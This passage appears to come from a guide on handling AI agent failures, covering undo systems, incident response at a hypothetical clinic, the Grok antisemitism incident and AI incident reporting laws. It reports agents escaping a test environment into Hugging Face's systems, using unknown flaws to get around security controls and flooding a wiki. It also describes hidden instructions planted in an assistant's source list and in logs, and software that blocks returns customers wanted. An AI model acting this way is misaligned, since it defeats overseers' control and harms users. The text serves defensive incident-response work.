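Waghmare and Sufi measured how many approval requests several policies would have created in 2,158 recorded runs of agents that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model. Asking before every action that changes something would have produced 1,895 requests in 1,209 harmless runs, or about 1.6 per run, and caught the harmful action in 18 of 29 attacks. Another policy also treated sending data to a destination not on an approved list as irreversible once the agent had read any data. This policy would have caught all 29 attacks with only nine more requests,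 but it would have missed the extra 11 if it hadn't counted web visits as a way to leak data. The recordings cannot show what a person would have approved or how the agent would have reacted to a refusal.

Deciding which actions are irreversible is difficult. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools into five classes and put 115 in the least reversible class. When Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had suggested, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the original. In almost all the other cases, Sufi rated the action as harder to undo.

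### Systems that undo an agent's work

Few researchers have built ways to undo an agent's actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in 27 of 435 works. Mechanisms that undo effects outside the agent, such as payments, were even rarer.

Patil and colleagues proposed GoEx, an early example of software that runs an agent's actions and offers to undo them. They argue that people can judge a result more easily than a plan, so the agent should act first and a person should check afterwards. For databases, GoEx can hold a change open until the user accepts it. For other services, it looks up the opposite action in a table or has the model suggest one, though the first suggestion may be wrong. If an action can't be undone, GoEx limits what the agent can access. The paper reports no measurements of how well the design works.

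Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested undo in STRATUS, a system whose AI agents repair faults in cloud systems. STRATUS records the cloud system's state, lets an agent run up to 20 commands and then compares the severity of the fault before and after. Severity is a weighted sum of alerts, broken service commitments and lost capacity. In one example, a repair temporarily raises severity from 12 to 18 and then lowers it to 9, so STRATUS keeps the change. In another, severity rises from 15 to 30, so an undo program reverses the commands, starting with the latest. STRATUS rejects commands that it cannot undo or replaces them with ones it can, for example by moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it.

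With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved nine of 13 repair problems when it could undo failed repairs and retry. When it could retry but not undo, it solved three, apparently because failed repairs had left the system harder to fix. With a single attempt, it solved two. The sample is small, and the full version took about 14 minutes per problem, compared with just over one minute for a single attempt. On a second set of 18 problems, it solved nine, but eight of those successes relied on a quirk of the test, in which restarting a component removed the fault.

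The safety guarantee also requires that the undo be exact, that no other agent change the system in the meantime, and that the severity measure register the harm. An agent that made the clinic's assistant tell urgent patients to wait would not trigger an alert or reduce capacity, so STRATUS would keep the change.

Even a documented undo can be incomplete. Waghmare and Sufi reversed a Git commit with the recommended command, but the command did not restore a merge that had been in progress. A team should rehearse each undo on a copy of its own system, including cases where someone else has made changes since the action being undone.

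### Do such limits make agents useless?

People use agents to get things done without supervision, and many useful actions are hard to reverse. An agent that needs permission for every payment, email and deletion may save its user little time. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that an agent without credentials is safe but can do almost nothing.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this objection in *POLAR*. Their software looks for a sequence of steps that would undo each proposed action, scores the sequence by its weakest step and blocks the action if the score is below 0.8. They tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Average task scores improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. On airline tasks, scores rose for the four weaker models but fell for the two strongest. The score of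 one of those two also fell on retail tasks, from 0.455 to 0.213. For the retailer, the software most often blocked returns and exchanges, which are probably what the customers had asked for.

The gains may not come from searching for a way to undo changes. In a separate test with one model on airline tasks, a version that blocked almost every change raised the score by 0.087, while the full version raised it by 0.080. The scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show how much harm the blocking prevented.

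Blocking actions is the crudest way to use information about reversibility. STRATUS solved more problems because it could undo its mistakes, which let it try repairs that would otherwise have been too risky. Delayed deletion and separate backups let an agent carry on as if the file were gone. But these methods help only with some actions. Waghmare and Sufi simulated saving a copy of a file before an agent added to it, which removed only one of the 1,904 approval requests in harmless runs. Most customer service consists of messages, bookings and payments, which saving a copy doesn't undo.

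The clinic can limit the damage from these actions without approving each one. If its agent sends 300 emails a day, approving them at 30 seconds each would take staff two and a half hours. The clinic could instead hold every email for ten minutes and cap the agent at 50 an hour. Someone who noticed a mistake within ten minutes could then cancel the emails before any patient saw them. If nobody noticed for an hour, about 40 patients would have the wrong date instead of 400. Alerts to nurses should skip the delay, because an urgent patient cannot wait ten minutes and a nurse can resolve a mistaken alert with a short phone call.

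## What should responders do in the first hours and days?

Most failures last long enough for people to step in, although an agent can delete a database in nine seconds. People can prevent more harm if they already know who is in charge, what they may switch off and which records to keep. Organisations usually settle these questions in an incident response plan. The main guidance on such plans deals with cyberattacks, so it only partly suits a failure like the clinic's.

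### The standard response cycle

The US standards agency NIST publishes a widely used guide to incident response, SP 800-61. The 2012 version described a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review. Containment limits the harm, eradication removes its cause, and recovery restores normal service.

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the guide's third revision, replaced the four phases with six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover ongoing preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the response itself. In 2012, incidents were fairly rare and teams usually recovered within a day or two, so they could save their lessons for a review at the end. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and the revision advises teams to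 share lessons as soon as they learn them. A nurse who discovers that the assistant misreads "tightness" should tell the other nurses immediately rather than wait for next month's meeting.

A team that applied the guide's definition of an incident literally might never declare one in the clinic's case. The definition covers events that endanger information or systems "without lawful authority", or that break laws or security policies, and every example involves an attacker. The clinic's own engineers wrote its faulty prompt, and they were authorized to do so.

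Most of the usual incident response procedures still work for AI failures. Nelson and colleagues advise teams to handle incidents by risk rather than order of arrival, consider naming a lead for each one, record what responders do, and look for the same problem elsewhere. But they left out technical instructions because these change too often, so responders need other guidance on what to do with a failing model.

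### What guidance on AI adds

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) judges a team's readiness by two criteria. Observability is how well the team can see what the system is doing and why. Controllability is how precisely the team can limit the system's effects. The institute names the four combinations, which might look like this at the clinic:

| | The team can control the system | The team cannot control the system |
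|---|---|---|
| **The team can observe the system** | Ideal: engineers find the faulty instruction and remove it | Limited control: engineers see that the provider's model has changed but cannot restore the old one |
| **The team cannot observe the system** | Limited observation: engineers can switch the assistant off, but no log shows why it failed | Unmanaged: nobody can trace the bad advice or stop it |

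The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response (Summary Edition)* (2026) warns of excessive shutdowns, because a team that cannot locate a fault may have to stop everything. In one of its scenarios, a call centre's AI tells customers that all returns are free because someone has hidden an instruction in the list of questions and answers it consults. A company with no record of the edit suspends the service, while one that can see the edit switches to a clean list and carries on. The argument is plausible, but the scenarios are invented, and the well-equipped company succeeds in all of them. The book also cautions that its approach is not a list of best practices.

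Microsoft's security team repairs AI failures in three stages. In the first hour, it tries to reduce active harm by blocking known bad inputs, adding filters or restricting access. Over the next 24 hours, it looks for wider patterns and extends these measures to thousands of related items, which requires automation. It fixes the source last, for example by updating a classifier or adjusting the model. It keeps monitoring after each stage, because one good reply does not prove that a fix works. The team warns that lists of blocked inputs are useless as a permanent defense because attackers adapt. It gives no figures on how often it meets the first-hour goal or how well its fixes last.

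The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, gives the most specific advice in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). The containment step depends on the type of system. Responders quarantine the suspect source if the system retrieves documents, reset its memory if it has one, and disable its tools if it is an agent. For a plain language model, one option is to lower the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words.

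Lowering the temperature, which makes the assistant's replies less random, could backfire at the clinic. If the assistant usually gives a bad reply to one particular wording, it could then give it every time. Lowering the temperature would probably make bad replies rarer if every urgent message has a one-in-five chance of getting one. The framework's six sample playbooks, which set out steps for particular incidents, all concern attacks, so the clinic would have to write its own.

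### Conflicting advice

The Coalition for Secure AI tells responders to make forensic copies before containment, whereas Microsoft tells them to stop the harm first and investigate in parallel. Suppose the clinic needs two minutes to copy the assistant's prompt and settings, and an hour to copy all its logs. At two bad replies a day, the chance of another one is about 0.3% in two minutes and 8% in an hour. The clinic should therefore copy only what containment would destroy before containing the problem. Editing the prompt may overwrite the old version, so the clinic should copy it first. Switching off the assistant's replies destroys neither the prompt nor the logs, so the clinic can do that immediately.

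The guidance also differs on who may take a system offline. Nelson and colleagues note that an organisation's leaders may reserve the decision to shut down a critical service. In the coalition's example, the incident commander, who runs the response, is accountable for this decision, and engineers carry it out after consulting lawyers. The clinic should authorise its commander in advance to take the system offline, because an hour spent trying to reach the manager carries the same 8% risk as an hour spent copying logs.

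### The clinic's first hour

At 9:00 on a Tuesday, a woman phones the clinic to say that her father is in hospital. He had written the evening before about "a bit of tightness" in his chest, and the assistant told him to wait until Friday. The clinic's hourly tests had missed the problem because all 14 test messages use plain terms such as "chest pain". The clinic has built its filter for urgent messages, but nurses have not started using it.

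At 9:05 the nurse who took the call declares an incident. She does not need proof that the assistant caused the harm, because, as Microsoft points out, a late alarm can do much more harm than an unnecessary one. In the coalition's example, the commander is also accountable for declaring an incident, but the clinic has no commander yet. It therefore lets any member of staff declare an incident and lets the commander cancel it later.

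The duty manager on the rota takes command, which leaves the clinic's best engineer free to look for the fault. A senior nurse takes charge of finding patients, and a receptionist writes down every decision and the time it was made.

Next, the commander sets the severity. The clinic's plan has three levels, and one credible report that someone could die or suffer lasting injury is enough to trigger the highest. If the plan ranked incidents by the number of bad replies, 5,000 messages with the wrong opening hours would rank above a dozen patients with untreated heart attacks.

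By 9:15 an engineer has copied the prompt and settings. Over the next hour, the team also secures:

- the full text that the model received for each message, including anything other software added to the prompt;
- the model's original replies, which engineers may not be able to reproduce;
- the exact version of the model;
- the records of alerts and tool calls; and
- a list of recent changes to any part of the system.

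The clinic needs these records to find the fault, and may later need them to explain it to a regulator or a court. Nelson and colleagues accept that not every incident requires formal evidence handling, in which each person who holds a record signs for it. Because a patient is in hospital, the clinic should ask a lawyer the same day whether this one does.

### How much to switch off

The commander can filter certain messages, switch off one feature, roll back to an earlier version or shut the whole assistant down. Her choice depends on how bad the harm could be and how well the team can locate the fault.

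| What the team knows | If the harm is minor, such as wrong opening hours | If the harm is severe, such as an urgent patient waiting at home |
|---|---|---|
| The fault affects a recognisable type of message | Filter those messages | Filter them at once, then switch off the feature in case the filter misses some |
| The fault affects one feature | Keep the feature running with a warning | Switch off the feature |
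| The fault began with a known change | Test the earlier version, then roll back | Switch off the feature first, then test the earlier version |
| Nobody knows where the fault is | Keep the assistant running while engineers investigate | Shut the assistant down and use a fallback |

At 9:15 the clinic's situation falls in the bottom right-hand corner of the table. The commander stops all the assistant's replies. Sending only messages with listed symptoms to nurses would leave the assistant answering the type of message it gets wrong, because "tightness" is not on the list. Every patient now gets the fixed reply with the emergency number, nurses answer messages with listed symptoms, and the rest wait.

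This is the broad shutdown that the Japan AI Safety Institute warns against, but here it is justified. If it lasts four hours, nearly 1,600 patients without a listed symptom will wait for an answer. A running assistant would give bad advice to one patient every 12 hours on average, so the shutdown would prevent a third of a case. If a dangerous failure costs $50,000, as in the escalation example, the shutdown is worthwhile as long as each delay costs less than about $10. Without a fallback, the shutdown would be much harder to justify, because every urgent patient who wrote in would be waiting without a clinician knowing.

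The commander also sets a time to review the decision. Nelson and colleagues suggest setting a time limit for each containment measure, from a few hours for an emergency workaround to two weeks for a temporary one. Without a limit, a workaround can become permanent because nobody remembers to remove it.

### Finding the patients and the fault

The prompt last changed six days earlier. Since then, the assistant has answered 60,000 messages, about 60 of them urgent. If it has mishandled two urgent messages a day, it has given dangerous advice to 12 patients, including the one the clinic knows about.

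Stopping the assistant doesn't help the other 11, so the senior nurse starts looking for them while the engineers investigate. She runs the clinic's filter over the past six days, which leaves 1,080 messages. At 30 seconds each, six nurses can read them in an hour and a half. They start with the most recent, because those patients are the most likely to still be waiting at home, and immediately phone anyone who may be in danger. With 90% recall, the filter should catch about 11 of the 12 mishandled messages. But it may also misread unusual wording, so the nurses separately search for "tight" and similar words.

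The clinic must also warn patients whom neither search finds. If it texted everyone who had written in the past six days and a third of them phoned, staff would spend about 1,000 hours on calls, and urgent callers might not get through. Texting only the senders of the 3,600 messages that mention a symptom would cut the calls to 60 hours. The text should tell patients not to rely on the earlier advice, list the symptoms that need an ambulance and give a separate phone number for everything else.

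Meanwhile, the engineers send the father's message to a copy of the assistant 50 times, and 40 of the replies tell him to wait. They then repeat the test while removing lines from the prompt one by one, a method called ablation. When they remove an instruction to treat "tightness and stiffness" as routine, none of 50 replies tells him to wait. The instruction comes from an old assistant that handled only physiotherapy bookings, and someone added it by accident when merging two prompts six days earlier.

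Ablation is less conclusive when several instructions act together. If either of two instructions is enough to cause the bad reply, removing them one at a time won't stop it, and the engineers may wrongly conclude that neither is a cause. They should also test removing instructions in groups.

By 1:15 pm the commander can narrow the containment. With the physiotherapy line removed, the assistant goes back to answering messages about appointments and opening hours. Nurses still handle every message that mentions a listed symptom, and the list now includes "tightness", because 50 good replies to one message are weak evidence of how the assistant will handle other wordings. The clinic also checks its other products. If its telephone assistant uses the merged prompt too, the incident is still going on there. Anthropic had this problem when it fixed stray characters in one Claude model but not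 in another.

The next day's work corresponds to Microsoft's second stage. The engineers test hundreds of informal descriptions of dangerous symptoms, such as "an elephant on my chest", and the nurses check past messages that resemble any the system mishandles. The commander hands over to a colleague before she is too tired to think clearly, and leaves a written summary of what the team knows, what it suspects and who is doing what. Microsoft also advises planning for the strain on responders, who may have to read disturbing material for days. At the clinic, the nurses who phone patients may learn that a patient has died, so they should not have to make those calls for a whole shift.

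### What a rollback can break

The clinic could instead have restored last week's prompt, which would have removed the physiotherapy line before anyone identified it. Rollback has this advantage, but it also reverses every other change since the earlier version. If the merged prompt also contained a new emergency phone number and a correction to the advice on fever in babies, restoring last week's prompt would send patients to a disconnected number and bring back the incorrect fever advice.

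An earlier version can have the same fault as the new one. When OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update, it returned to a March version that was sycophantic too.

Other parts of the system may no longer be compatible with the restored version. For example, a company that rolled back an embedding model but not its document index could recreate the mismatch behind the nine-day indexing fault. The provider may also have retired the old model, making a rollback impossible.

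Removing only the faulty line keeps more of the current prompt, but it produces a prompt that the clinic has never used. The clinic has at least seen how a complete earlier version performs, although the conditions around it have changed since. Either way, the clinic should keep a test for every fault it has fixed and run all of them before the restored version answers a patient. Nelson and colleagues similarly advise responders to check backups for damage before using them. The assistant is already offline, so the clinic can take an hour to run these tests.

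If the bad change is one of eight, engineers can find it in three rounds by testing the version halfway between the last good one and the current one, then repeatedly halving the remaining range. If each urgent test message has a one-in-five chance of revealing the fault, 30 messages per round leave almost no chance of missing it. This method assumes that a single change caused the fault, so it might not have worked for GPT-4o, where OpenAI suspected a combination of changes.

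### xAI's response to Grok's posts

The merged physiotherapy prompt resembles the fault that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025. Grok replies to users who tag it on X. According to xAI's statement, reproduced on the web page *groks instructies*, the fault began at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, when an update to software that feeds the bot added outdated instructions but left the language model unchanged.

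The next day, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". It repeated one antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour, according to a bipartisan letter from members of the US Congress, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Rosen, Lankford and colleagues, 2025).

xAI noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and began to investigate, but it did not disable the bot on X until about 3:13 pm, 16 hours after the update. If "morning" means before noon in California, Grok stayed online for more than three hours after xAI knew of the problem. The shutdown affected only the bot on X, and xAI's other services kept running. It may also have happened in steps, since NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Grok first stopped giving text answers and only later stopped posting images.

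That evening, xAI said it was removing the posts and had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it. On Wednesday, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" (Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025)). The full explanation and an apology for "horrific behavior" came late on Friday, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

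xAI used ablations to find the responsible instructions and named three. One told Grok not to be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce hate speech already present in a thread. The statement includes no test results, so outsiders cannot tell whether one line was enough or how often each combination produced such posts.

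xAI deleted the added instructions and restructured the surrounding software. It then simulated the posts and threads that had set Grok off, which was a good test because it covered the whole system. It also said it had added monitoring and new checks before releases, and promised to publish the bot's new system prompt. Publication helps outsiders less than it might seem. Other code had added the outdated instructions, so a published prompt could look harmless while the model received something different.

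Critics doubted the explanation. The historian Angus Johnston called it "easily falsified", according to a news report reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*. Engadget notes that some of the posts came without any prompting, which is hard to explain if Grok was only echoing its users. Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025) points to another possible cause. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI had changed Grok's public instructions to tell it not to "shy away" from politically incorrect claims.

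The timing also suggests that the update was not the only cause. Axios quotes a Grok post from 5 July, two days before the update, that repeated a trope about Jewish people in Hollywood. The outdated instructions may have made the behaviour much worse, but removing them would not have fixed whatever produced the earlier post.

The incident also raised doubts about xAI's earlier fixes. In May, Grok had questioned the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and promised checks to prevent anyone from changing the prompt without review. Rosen, Lankford and colleagues asked which checks it had introduced and whether the July update had gone through the normal tests. Reviewing only edits to the prompt would not have caught instructions that arrived through other software.

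Some effects outlasted the repair. According to a later xAI statement quoted by Willison (2025), the newly released Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI changed the prompts again. The clinic has a similar risk if the assistant saved its bad advice in patients' records, since it may later treat "tightness, routine" as a medical fact. Correcting those records is therefore part of the repair, even though the faulty instruction is gone.

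### AI agents as responders

The first responder to an overnight alarm could be an AI agent that reads the logs. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. At 2:33 am one Sunday, an alarm went off for stalling replies from a model. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, with links to its evidence and a recommended next step, and left the decision to the engineer on call.

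The agent has read-only access to Amazon's cloud accounts, and 96.9% of its tool calls only read information. It chooses from 107 written playbooks and opens only the one that fits the alarm. In one case, it matched each error to the server group that had handled the request and found that two groups produced 96.5% of the errors. The alarm had looked like a capacity shortage across the whole model, so the finding saved engineers from looking in the wrong place.

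These figures come from the Kiro team itself, and they don't show how often the agent is right. The Sunday diagnosis still left two possible causes, a software bug or a problem with adding capacity. The share of read-only calls is also a poor measure of risk. At that share, 31 of every 1,000 calls can change something, and PocketOS lost its database to a single call. The Kiro team does restrict the calls that can make changes, which matters more than how few there are.

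The agent may also depend on the service it investigates. It runs on Kiro's command-line program, whose requests normally go through the system the team maintains, so a complete outage could disable the agent too unless it has a separate route. The agent's memory also adds each saved correction to every future session, so a false one could mislead every later investigation. Somarouthu acknowledges that the process for saving these corrections once accepted whatever text was pending.

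Some people want agents to repair systems as well. In the Japan AI Safety Institute's scenario about mislabelled training data, an AI finds the bad data and restores the model before any person intervenes. The software developer Boris Tane, who founded a company based on this idea, argues that agents should respond first and call a person only when they encounter something new.

Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects AI agents to handle many incidents successfully, but worries about one that they cannot solve and do not hand over. The agents make the problem worse, and people join only after several failed fixes. Responders then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have done to the system, perhaps while the agents are still changing it. He adds that engineers can usually predict how a colleague will behave, but agents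 may pursue a goal in ways that no colleague would. He cites a conference talk by OpenAI about incidents in which agents used previously unknown software flaws to get around security controls.

Hochstein is predicting this and gives no example of such an outage. But tests of STRATUS, the repair system that can undo its own changes, offer some support for the prediction. STRATUS solved far fewer problems when it could not undo failed repairs. Tane's argument is strongest for routine faults at night, when nobody might otherwise act for an hour.

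For now, the clinic should let an AI agent investigate the failure but not repair the system. The agent could search six days of messages in minutes, suggest which patients to phone first and draft a timeline that links to each record. The nurses would still need to run their own search, because an agent built on the same model as the assistant might also read "tightness" as routine. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that attackers can target AI investigation tools too, and logs can contain text that an attacker wrote to mislead the agent, so it should work in an isolated environment.

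The clinic can allow one exception. If the hourly tests fail at night, software can switch patients to the fixed reply without approval, because the clinic has tested that step and staff can easily reverse it. Any further changes should wait for the engineer on call, who should first revoke any permission the agent has to change the system, so that nothing else alters it while she works.

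## Who has to be told, and how soon?

While the clinic's nurses phone the patients who may be in danger, other people also need to hear about the failure. Any business that uses the same assistant has patients at risk too. An authority may be entitled to a report, and other clinics may have made the same mistake with their own prompts. These groups need different facts at different times. If the clinic waited until it knew the cause before announcing the failure, the patients would hear too late.

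### People at risk

Patients need to know what to do now. The clinic can tell them that before it has found the fault, so its text on Tuesday morning might read:

> Since last Wednesday, our automated assistant has told some patients with serious symptoms to wait. Please do not rely on its advice. If you have pain or tightness in your chest, or trouble breathing, call an ambulance now. For anything else, phone the number below. We will write again by Friday.

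The second message can tell each patient whether the assistant's reply to them was wrong, what the clinic has changed and how to complain. If a patient has died, a senior clinician should speak to the family instead.

The text goes to the senders of 3,600 messages. Only about 12 of them got dangerous advice, so 299 of every 300 recipients will worry for nothing, and answering their calls costs about $3,600 in nurses' time. But the clinic's filter misses about 1.2 of the 12 patients on average. At $50,000 for each dangerous failure, the expected harm is $60,000, so the text is worth the $3,600 if at least 6% of the missed patients act on it in time. The clinic could not send such warnings every week, though, because patients would stop reading them.

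The law does little to make sure that patients hear about a failure. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, incident reports go to authorities. A patient can ask for an explanation of some decisions that rely on a high-risk AI system, but must already suspect a problem to think of asking. The EU's data protection law does require organisations to tell people about a leak of their personal data that puts them at high risk. This requirement could cover the clinic's agent emailing one patient's health details to another, but not the advice to wait.

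### Customers and operators of similar systems

Suppose the clinic also rents its assistant to two smaller practices. The clinic needs to tell them by 9:15, when it stops its own assistant, because their patients are in the same danger. It also needs to tell them which version is faulty and when the fault began, so they can search six days of messages instead of a year's. Their contracts should set a time limit in minutes for this notice, since the legal deadlines for reporting to authorities are mostly in days.

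Sometimes an outsider has to tell the operator about a failure. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into part of Hugging Face's systems. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of this only when Hugging Face told it, several weeks after the event. Every operator therefore needs a published address for such warnings and someone to read them.

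Other clinics need to know how the failure happened, but not whom it affected. Two sentences would be enough: "An instruction from an old physiotherapy assistant was still present after a merge and caused the system to class chest tightness as routine. Tests that used only plain terms missed the problem." The clinic could send this explanation to its professional association and a public incident database as soon as its engineers have confirmed it.

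Disclosing security flaws takes more care, because a public description can help attackers. OpenAI's *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy* is to report flaws the company finds in other people's software privately to the maintainers, and to avoid public trackers by default. The fault at the clinic gives attackers nothing to use, so security is no reason to delay disclosing it.

### What the laws require

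Two articles of the EU AI Act require incident reports. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or built into medical devices. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. In the United States, California regulates developers of frontier models, the largest and most advanced, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. The road safety agency NHTSA collects crash reports on automated vehicles.

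The EU entries below follow the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarises the main state deadlines.

| Duty | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The company that puts a high-risk system on the market | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Set by each EU country, with some exceptions |
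| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | A serious incident involving the model | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code adds limits in days | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | The developer of a frontier model | A "critical safety incident", such as loss of control of a model that injures someone | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers |
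| New York, RAISE Act | A large frontier developer | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
| NHTSA's crash reporting order, 2025 version | A company that makes or operates automated vehicles | A crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or sets off an airbag | 5 days | Civil penalties, such as the $1.5 million that Cruise paid |

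Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect on the same day as New York's. It will also require large developers to pay for annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

A company has to report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or probably did, and no later than the limits in Article 73. Those limits can start running when a customer becomes aware of the incident, even if the company doesn't yet know. If a customer takes 12 days to mention a serious injury, the company has three days left to report it. If someone died, the report is already two days late. The Act therefore allows an incomplete first report, with the full one to follow.

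Article 73 also affects the repair. A company must inform the authorities before it carries out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The clinic's engineers removed lines from a copy of the prompt, so their tests did not change the live assistant. Deleting the faulty line from the live assistant is a repair rather than an investigation, but the clinic would be wise to save the old version and email the authority first, though it does not have to wait for a reply.

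Each country sets its own penalty for failing to report under Article 73, because the article is not on the Act's list of breaches that can bring fines of €15 million or 3% of turnover. The exceptions are systems that the EU's AI Office supervises directly, for which the higher fines cover every applicable part of the Act. These are mainly systems whose maker also developed the underlying model and systems that belong to very large online platforms.

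Article 55 sets no deadline in days. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. These reports go to the AI Office and national authorities, not the public. Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

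### Did the EU postpone Article 73?

In July 2026 the EU postponed most of its rules for high-risk systems. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and national authorities that were behind schedule. Lawyers have described its effect on incident reporting differently.

Article 73 formally kept its original date. The amendment postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and until 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices, but Article 73 is in Chapter IX. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that duties the amendment does not address keep their original dates, and Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* lists Article 73 as applicable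 since 2 August 2026.

But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules defining them are in Section 1 of Chapter III. Until those rules apply, a company can argue that no system is legally high-risk, so it has nothing to report. Before lawmakers formally adopted the amendment, Pinsent Masons included incident reporting among the high-risk rules facing delay.

Article 111 strengthens that argument. For high-risk systems already on the market when the Chapter III rules start, it applies the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exempts nearly every system in use today from Article 73, even though that article is formally in force. The main exception is systems for public authorities, which have until August 2030 to comply.

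A regulator could still object that the drafters listed exactly which sections were postponed and left out Article 73. Until a court or the European Commission settles the question, a company risks little by reporting anyway, but would be relying on an untested argument if it stayed silent.

### The clinic's failure under these laws

If the clinic is in the EU, the duty to report would probably fall on the clinic as the assistant's "provider", the AI Act's term for whoever puts a system into service under its own name. Another company supplies the model, but the clinic's engineers wrote the prompt and built the service.

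If the assistant counts as a medical device, however, the AI Act requires reports only of fundamental rights breaches and leaves harm to patients to the EU's medical device regulation. That regulation already requires manufacturers to report serious incidents within 15 days, or ten if someone dies. The clinic should therefore find out before a failure whether its assistant is a device, because that determines whether it currently has a duty to report.

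If the assistant is not a device, it could still be high-risk, because the Act lists the triage of emergency patients as a high-risk use. In practice, the assistant also determines which patients a nurse sees first, and a regulator would probably give that more weight than any argument from the clinic that it mostly handles appointments.

Once the high-risk rules apply, the father's case would meet the definition of a serious incident if the delay seriously harmed his health. The assistant did not injure him itself, but the Act covers systems that lead to harm "directly or indirectly" (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*). The Commission's draft guidance of 26 September 2025 (European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025)) treats a wrong medical analysis as reportable if it causes harm through a doctor's later decision,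 according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance*. The link is more direct in the father's case, because no doctor came between the assistant's advice and any harm.

The clinic learned of the case at 9:00 on Tuesday, so the latest it could report would be 15 days later, on a Wednesday. But by Tuesday afternoon its engineers have traced the bad advice to the physiotherapy instruction, so it should report that day. Near misses do not count, so if the other 11 patients came to no serious harm, the clinic would have to report only the father's case. If it reported no more than that, the authority would learn about only one of the 12 patients.

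The laws on frontier models would not apply to the clinic, because they regulate companies that train such models and the clinic has only written a prompt for one. They also cover much larger harms, or unusual events such as losing control of a model. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a similar threshold. The clinic put 12 people at risk, and its model was not out of control, because it was following its instruction.

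The model's supplier might be subject to those laws, but it would have no reason to report a fault in a customer's prompt. If the fault were in the model, the supplier might not find out unless the clinic told it.

Most failures by deployers also fall outside the reporting rules. PocketOS lost its database, but no one was hurt. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars stopped and one of them delayed an ambulance. Federal crash reporting did not cover the delay because the car had not crashed. Legislators wrote these rules for particular products or for disasters, but an ordinary failure can harm a dozen people through a product that no specific rule covers.

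### OpenAI's disclosure process

Even companies that train frontier models have failures that fit no legal category. On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026)).

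OpenAI said that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended. The Next Web objected that OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice, which sets reporting deadlines. But it conceded that posts on a dormant wiki fit none of the code's categories cleanly, since they caused no security breach or measurable harm.

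OpenAI published its process on 16 September. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that any employee can flag a suspected case, which the safety and alignment teams then review and assign to one of three tracks:

| Track | Target for public disclosure |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
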